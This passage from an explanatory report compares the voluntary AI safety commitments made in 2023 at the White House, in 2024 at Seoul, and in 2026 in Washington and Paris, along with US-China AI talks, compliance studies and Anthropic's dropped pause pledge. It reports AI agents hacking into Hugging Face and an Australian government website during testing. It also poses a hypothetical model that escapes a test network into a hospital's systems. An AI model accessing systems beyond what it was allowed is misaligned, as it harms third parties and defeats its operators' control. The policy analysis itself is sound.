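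The leaders discussed AI within the deadline, and their governments could count that as the promised exchange. News reports of the visit do not mention a separate session where specialists compared tests or settled how the incident channel would work. The presidents also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, and their short conversation about AI could not have replaced such a session.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement covers all military decisions but the second covers only major actions, so it is unclear whether a drone could choose a minor target on its own. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed over nuclear weapons, because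 someone who is only notified of a decision is arguably involved in it.

The evidence for this agreement is thin and comes from Bessent's television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* cites no joint text. Frudd asked the White House for details and had received no reply by publication. Xi's reported remarks on human control were more general. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. This expansion is compatible with keeping humans involved, but it makes the lack of a definition of that involvement more important.

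### Does rivalry rule out an agreement?

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would work on joint guardrails, and said at the same press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins." If both governments believe the winner takes everything, neither has much reason to accept a limit that the other might secretly break, and neither wants foreign inspectors in its laboratories. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

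Events in November support that view. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the American Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Trump had sought AI talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected more restrictions would only make Chinese firms self-sufficient. If China's government also sees the offer of talks as a sign of weakness, it may see little need to compromise.

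Rivals have nevertheless agreed on ways to reduce dangers they shared. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents between their navies, while both kept building weapons. Neither arrangement required one side to trust the other's intentions. Loss of control over AI is a similar danger in that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a system its own operators cannot stop. Bessent similarly said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

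Some Chinese scholars also see room for cooperation. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Cui Fan, an economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. China might accept such an arrangement for exchanging warnings, which would require China to give up little, but it would be far less likely to accept a limit on training that kept its companies behind American ones.

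The incident channel is therefore a sensible place to start, and the July intrusion shows how it might help. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing could have mistaken the intrusion for an American state attack, and a prompt explanation might have kept them from retaliating. But governments would rely on companies for the information they need to explain an incident, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, so Washington could not have explained it any sooner.

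An AI channel between the two governments also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had a line for such emergencies. An AI channel could fail the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. The governments could reduce that risk by having technical staff run the channel and speak every week, so that calls are routine and no minister has to approve them.

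Exchanging test methods is harder but still possible. Both countries want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and they could compare ways of measuring this without revealing their own models' scores. They would have to leave out some tests, because a good test of hacking ability can also show an adversary what to train for. CAISI would be the natural American partner, but it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing.

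Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks could collapse too, because the same officials negotiate both.

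## What do AI companies promise at these gatherings?

AI companies have made four main sets of promises about frontier models: at the White House in July 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, at the White House again in September 2026, and at the meeting convened from Paris that November. All four are voluntary, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed every one. Only the Seoul commitments include a promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, and each company decides what "too dangerous" means. The list excludes the Dumfries House Principles because no company signed them.

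### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023, over three months before the Bletchley summit. Eight more, including Nvidia, Cohere and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Four of the eight promises bear directly on control. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments and one another, to guard the files of unreleased models against theft, and to publish a report on each significant new model they release. The other four promises were to reward outsiders who find faults, label AI-generated content,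 research social harms, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, so a smaller model with one dangerous skill could fall outside them. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering much the same issues came into force.

No company promised in 2023 to withhold a model. A developer could find a dangerous ability in a model, report it and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

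### Seoul's promise to stop

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The first group included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although China's government did not sign the Seoul texts. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

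The strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can bring its risk below a threshold. A company sets this threshold in advance, at the point where a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. It then assesses how close its model comes to that point before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If the model comes too close, the company adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and estimates how much risk is left. It may continue only if that risk is below the threshold.

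An example with invented figures shows how much a company's decision can depend on its estimates. Suppose a company will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack. It estimates the risk without safeguards at 1 in 1,000. If safeguards prevent 95% of such attacks, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000 and the company may go ahead. If they prevent only 80%, the risk is 1 in 5,000 and it must stop. Nobody can measure how well safeguards prevent rare attacks with that much precision, and the company making the estimate also wants to sell the model. In practice, companies have mostly defined their thresholds by what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability of a disaster.

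The companies set the thresholds themselves. They agreed that trusted outsiders should contribute, including their home governments "as appropriate", and that they should explain how they chose each threshold, but no outsider can veto one. A cautious company may therefore have to stop sooner than a rival with a more dangerous model and a higher threshold. The commitments also don't prevent a company from raising a threshold when its model gets close to it.

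This arrangement was defensible in 2024, because governments had only just begun to test frontier models and a limit written into law might have been out of date within a year. Published thresholds would also let outsiders compare companies and criticise the lax ones. The promise to stop covers development as well as deployment, so it can apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

In a February 2025 commentary, *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with specific commitments from large AI firms to test their systems with a network of safety institutes. The Seoul wording is looser than that, since companies promised only to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Olson that governments should have used the Paris summit to make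 the promises compulsory by requiring companies to run safety tests before release and share the results.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. News organisations called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

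The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Huang had made almost the same argument to the King at Dumfries House 12 days earlier. On this point, the wording is closer to Huang's position than to that of Amodei, who had called for industry-wide coordination that month.

The accord has four points. Companies will use internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. An internal team will check that the controls work. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

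An external auditor could be valuable, but only if there is a firm standard to audit against. A company usually pays its own financial auditor, but the auditor applies accounting standards that the company did not write. Without a similar standard for AI, an auditor could confirm only that a company had followed its own rules, however weak they were.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Euronews, *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development*, 2026), but it is not legally enforceable. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and five days later he put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which may be the appointment he meant. Early reports of the accord mention no deadlines, although a White House task force gave companies deadlines for a set of commitments in early December.

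### Who signed the Paris text?

President Emmanuel Macron convened the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. Macron wrote afterwards that France had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: independent evaluation, shared alerts and the responsibility of developers. But not everyone signed; Scott Bessent represented the United States, yet Stanciuc lists neither the United States nor China among the signatories.

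The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also lists four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' list leaves out Sakana AI and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

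The Dutch count of nine governments is almost certainly too high. According to the French communiqué that ABC Color reported, those nine are exactly the governments whose leaders attended, so someone probably copied the attendance list. Japan chose not to sign the text. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the day after the meeting that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Andy Burnham joined the call, but not that he signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also gives six governments and ten companies.

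The versions also differ slightly in wording. In the French and Dutch versions, participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which went online about an hour before the French one, lacks "verification", perhaps because Canada used an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect because the word appears in a list of shared concerns, not a promise.

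### What the Paris signatories committed to

The signatories word some points more strongly than others. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to putting shutdown mechanisms in place. They only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards, and only "recognize the importance" of internal rules that require continuous risk management and protect researchers who report problems.

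Even the commitments have gaps. Developers promise to "disclose" risks but do not say to whom, although ABC Color reports that they will inform the public. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets in a few chosen testers could keep this promise without changing anything. They also promise to have the means to shut down their systems when things go wrong, but do not say what would oblige them to use them. BetaKit overstates this as a commitment to shut the systems down.

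News reports are partly right that companies pledged to share warnings of serious incidents. All the signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the detailed passage they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious cyber and AI control incidents. The best part of this passage is the reference to "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses such as the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

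The most demanding commitment is "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. How much this requires depends on the country. The EU already has legal duties for general-purpose models, so a company selling there would partly be promising to obey the law. The US government did not sign and opposes new regulation, so OpenAI may have few standards to comply with for a model it uses only internally in California.

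The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out, and do not repeat Seoul's promise to stop. The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring company commitments together in a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. Sixteen companies had done something similar at Seoul, but Paris added a single text that both governments and companies signed.

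### The four sets compared

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Seven at first; sixteen by July 2024 | Sixteen at first; twenty later | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| **Main promises** | Test before release; share information on dangers; guard model files; publish reports | Set thresholds; publish a safety framework; stop if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Monitor models in training and use; prevent unintended hacking; have controls checked | Disclose known risks; support outside evaluation; build shutdown mechanisms; comply with national standards |
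| **Deadline** | None | Framework due by February 2025 | None reported at signing | None |
| **Who checks** | The company and outside testers | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | Independent evaluators and national authorities, with no new inspectorate |
| **After a breach** | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No legal penalty | No stated penalty |

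Breaking a promise could still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a firm that advertises a safeguard it does not use. But the commission would have to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to customers, which would be difficult if the promise was qualified by a phrase such as "where appropriate".

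### One model under four sets of promises

Suppose an American company that has signed all four texts is about to release its most powerful model. Without human help, the model breaks into a well-defended computer network that testers built for a final test. It has never tried to break into a network without being asked.

**Under the 2023 commitments**, the company was right to look for this ability, because cyberattacks are on the list of dangers to test for. It must protect the model's files and should work towards telling governments and other developers what it found. It may release the model the same day. If it does release the model, it must publish a report that covers its safety tests, but it can leave out details that would help attackers.

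Under the Seoul commitments, the company must check the result against its own framework. If unaided break-ins count as an intolerable risk under that framework, the company must add safeguards, such as giving the hacking ability only to customers whose identity it has checked, and reassess the model. If criminals could still easily get round those safeguards, the company must not release the model or develop it further. But if the company's threshold is the ability to shut down a national power grid, the same result might not trigger any action.

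Under the September accord, the controls should detect the ability, and the internal team should confirm that the controls are working. The company must also ensure that the model does not hack anything "in unintended ways". So far it hasn't, because the testers asked for the break-in. The published points do not require the company to delay the release because of what the model can do.

Under the Paris text, the company must disclose the ability as a known risk. It must also support an independent evaluation if one is appropriate and proportionate, which would be hard to deny in this case. It must be able to shut the model down, even during internal use, and must meet any national standard that applies. If no authority has set a standard, the company can release the model once it meets the other requirements.

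Now suppose in the next test the model leaves the practice network and enters a hospital's computers. The September accord becomes much more relevant, because the company's controls have failed to prevent unintended access. The break-in is also plainly an "AI control incident" of the kind the Paris signatories want people to report. But the company has not promised to tell the hospital within a set number of hours, and no text names an office it must call. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should reassess the risk, since its earlier estimate presumably assumed that the model would stay in the practice network.

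### Why companies sign

The most obvious reason for companies to sign is their reputation. Euronews links the September accord to strong public and political pressure to regulate the industry. It notes that OpenAI had revealed the previous week that one of its agents hacked an Australian government website during testing. Signing beside a president lets a company show concern quickly, and the company has to change little if it already does most of what it promises.

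Companies can also use voluntary texts to influence later laws. The Paris declaration includes several things that companies want. Its first point of agreement is the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Governments also recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Signatories want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which matter commercially to Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face. These clauses aren't bad policy just because companies want them, and clearer liability would also help victims. But lawmakers who start from this text will start from a compromise that companies have already accepted.

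A third reason is assurance about rivals, because a company loses less by delaying a model if its competitors delay theirs too. Without that assurance, each may rush even though all would prefer to slow down. A government host can make coordination easier, because competitors that privately agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law.

Promises give this assurance only if the main rivals sign them and can see that the others are complying. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not sign the Paris text, Microsoft did not sign the September accord, and no Chinese developer signed either. Much of what the companies promised to do also happens inside their laboratories, where competitors cannot see it.

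At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Three months later, OpenAI signed an accord that makes each company responsible for its own technology. Altman may sincerely want public rules and still accept weaker ones while he waits, but OpenAI's signature makes it easier for Trump to argue that public rules are unnecessary.

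### Why governments accept promises in place of law

Governments can obtain a promise from companies faster than they can pass a law. Trump and the companies signed the September accord about five weeks after detailed reports on the Hugging Face intrusion appeared, whereas a law can take years to pass and put into effect. Governments also lack staff who can write technical limits. Many have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction, but they can still sign an agreement alongside one.

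The US government has fewer such excuses. A week before the G7 discussion, the Trump administration issued a directive preventing foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful technology, SecurityWeek reports. The government could restrict a frontier developer when it wanted to, so Trump's reliance on voluntary safety promises is largely a choice, in keeping with his opposition to international rules. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) contrasts that opposition with Canada's support for oversight.

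Canada's own position is less clear than that contrast suggests. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But he also announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed the Paris text, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A government that invests in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer a promise to a strict law. Canada has also put C$150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI, less than a tenth of the Cohere investment. When the public objected to data centres' noise, pollution, and water and electricity use, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, chose another voluntary agreement.

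Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had no problem with anything in the Paris text and that "this is what we need". But he objected that it did not assign regulators to follow up, and he did not expect the promises to work without them.

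## What became of earlier promises?

AI companies have kept some of the promises they made in 2023 and 2024, mostly the easier ones. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul had published a safety framework. By mid-2026, expert reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause. Governments set up the testing institutes and the scientific report they had planned, but later renamed several institutes and narrowed the work of some. Legislators in Europe and a few American states have made parts of the companies' promises compulsory.

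### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in the companies' published documents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced its grades for the Seoul commitments nine days after the deadline for publishing a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the published frameworks commit each company to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades a wider range of safety practices.

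| Study | Companies | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All 16 White House signatories | 30 yes-or-no indicators; company documents up to the end of 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| The Midas Project | First 16 Seoul signatories | Letter grades for published policies | Ten missed part of the commitment; six got an F; Anthropic highest with B- |
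| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies with frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine, including seven Seoul signatories | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts; evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

The scores depend heavily on the criteria. Anthropic got 80% on the White House list but only 34% from Stelling's group, whose criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed serious risks for decades. A company could keep most of its 2023 promises and still fall far short of the safety standards in those industries.

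Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All sixteen White House signatories described what their models can do, which also helps sell them. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them earned those points only because they made no models that generate sound or pictures. Every company also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

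Companies scored lowest on protecting the files of unreleased models from theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because no company got full marks and the other five could not have raised the average above 21%.

### What public documents can and cannot show

A zero on the White House list does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Two of the researchers separately scored each company and agreed on about 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest, and much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

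A good score can also overstate what a company has done. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies acted because of the commitments or would have done the same things anyway. They found that the first companies to sign scored much higher than those that joined in September 2023, and suspect that the promises already fitted the early signatories' business.

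Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they scored whether a commitment appears in a framework and did not check whether staff follow it. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House list, yet in 2026 it ran tests without its usual monitoring, and those tests led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Even a promise that companies appear to have kept can be impossible to check. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed an agreement in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum reported in February 2026 that its members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

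One remedy is to let an outsider inspect a company's internal records and report whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The reviewer would see much more than an academic reading the company's website, but the company would still choose and pay the reviewer.

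### Who published a safety framework?

Companies had until the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, includes eleven, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose framework was only a draft. Of the other nine signatories, seven had published nothing of the kind, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The twenty signatories include companies that the UK government added to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the deadline.

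The Midas Project counted only six of the original sixteen signatories as having fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI failed its test, though METR lists a document from each. METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also judged whether it contained everything the company had promised.

Progress since then has been slow. By December 2025 METR had added Nvidia and replaced xAI's draft with a final version, bringing the total to twelve. The six that had published nothing were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that this group included all three Chinese signatories. The other three were from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and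 Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most powerful models give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. It could therefore have an unpublished framework, but that would not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish one.

The published frameworks leave companies much freedom. Stelling and colleagues often found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most described measures against loss of control as topics for future research. Seven of the twelve gave their internal auditors no role.

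Much of what is missing from one company's AI risk management framework already exists in a competitor's. Stelling's group combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and found that a company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. This weakens any argument that AI risk management is too new for companies to do better.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

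Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025, claiming it beat rivals by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this broke Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models.

Google first defended the release as experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

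Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August, the activist group PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. The signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, argued that calling a model experimental does not excuse a company from its safety obligations once the public can use the model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible,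 publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their work.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said it had given AISI the model only after the release.

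Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing safety information, so Google could say that a late report still counts. Its position is weaker on outside testing, because the Seoul signatories had promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risk, and Google named those outsiders only after journalists and politicians asked. AISI's late access matters more for safety than the late report, because if AISI had found a serious danger, hundreds of millions of people would already have had the model.

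Other companies also launched AI systems without publishing a safety report at the time, and PauseAI chose Google partly because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. TIME reported in August that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI published its report on a research tool called Deep Research 22 days after the launch, and issued none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. In each case the company itself decided when a model counted as released or which models the promise covered.

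### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If its safety work fell behind, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

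Version 3.0 removed that requirement when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons at length in an announcement that does not use the word "pause".

Some of the reasons are scientific. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they do not show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

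Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It now judged that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards its future models would need. As an example, it cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model files against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

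The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances, but this requirement did not apply to the models Anthropic had at the time.

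GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also reports Anthropic's argument that if a careful company stops alone, it may fall behind less careful ones, leaving the world less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, adds that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

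Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but it was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause matters only because stopping may hurt the company, and a company that abandons the promise when competition intensifies drops it just when it might have made a difference. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. The escape clause makes Anthropic's conduct more honest, since readers of the full policy had a warning, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than many people believed.

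The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop, which applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic has not withdrawn from that promise, but it can avoid openly contradicting it by redefining its own thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar changes elsewhere. They said that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns on AI risk and is not a neutral judge, but Anthropic's own statement confirms the most prominent example.

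Since then, as the institute notes, both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms everyone can check. Neither offered to go first, though both delayed some work on their own initiative after the incidents of summer 2026. Those delays show that a company can pause without a pledge, but each company decided how long its own delays would last.

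Frequent revisions make any promise harder to follow. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, four revisions after the company dropped the pledge.

### The national institutes and their network

Governments kept many of their promises to set up new institutions. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others set up their own institutes.

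The British institute has the strongest record. In 2024 it published free software for testing models, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Late in 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which is close to what the companies and governments had discussed at Bletchley.

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's narrower remit still included loss of control, which became a main subject of its letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026. The institute remains well funded but still depends on companies to grant it access.

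The American institute has changed more. It has been renamed twice and no longer publishes its findings on particular models, so other governments can learn less from the institute with the closest ties to most leading developers.

The institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The network has organised joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The institutes began with one of Meta's open-weight models and later tested AI agents in several languages.

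Joint tests are useful because two competent teams can get different results from the same model, for example if one gives it more time or better tools. Governments could not enforce a shared threshold without first agreeing on how to measure it. But the network has no power to make a company hand over a model or to publish a result that a member wants to keep private.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the work accurately, and leaving out "safety" probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. It also suggests a narrower purpose, since a network can measure how well a model hacks without deciding how much hacking ability is too much.

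### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, ahead of New Delhi. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology.

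Governments have probably kept their Bletchley promise of a shared scientific report more fully than any other promise they made there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had more than 100 expert contributors, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. It gives officials who disagree about policy a common account of the evidence, including on loss of control. It also cites the White House compliance study and the study of safety frameworks, so the evidence on broken promises reached the governments that had obtained those promises.

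However, the report does not recommend policies, and no government has to respond to its findings. The United States also declined to endorse the 2026 edition after supporting the previous one. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also helps to lead, now covers much of the same material under a formal mandate, which the report never had. Many of the same experts may end up writing similar assessments for both.

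### Which promises became law?

When the companies signed at Seoul, Bengio welcomed their commitments but said governments would need to back them with formal regulation. The EU was already doing so, and its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also acted, through SB 315.

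The table matches clauses of the EU, California and New York rules with earlier promises. "Documented" means that legislators or the text of the law mention the connection. A resemblance alone may be a coincidence, or two groups may have borrowed from the same experts.

| Earlier promise | Closest legal duty | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | California and New York: large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Documented for companies' voluntary frameworks in general |
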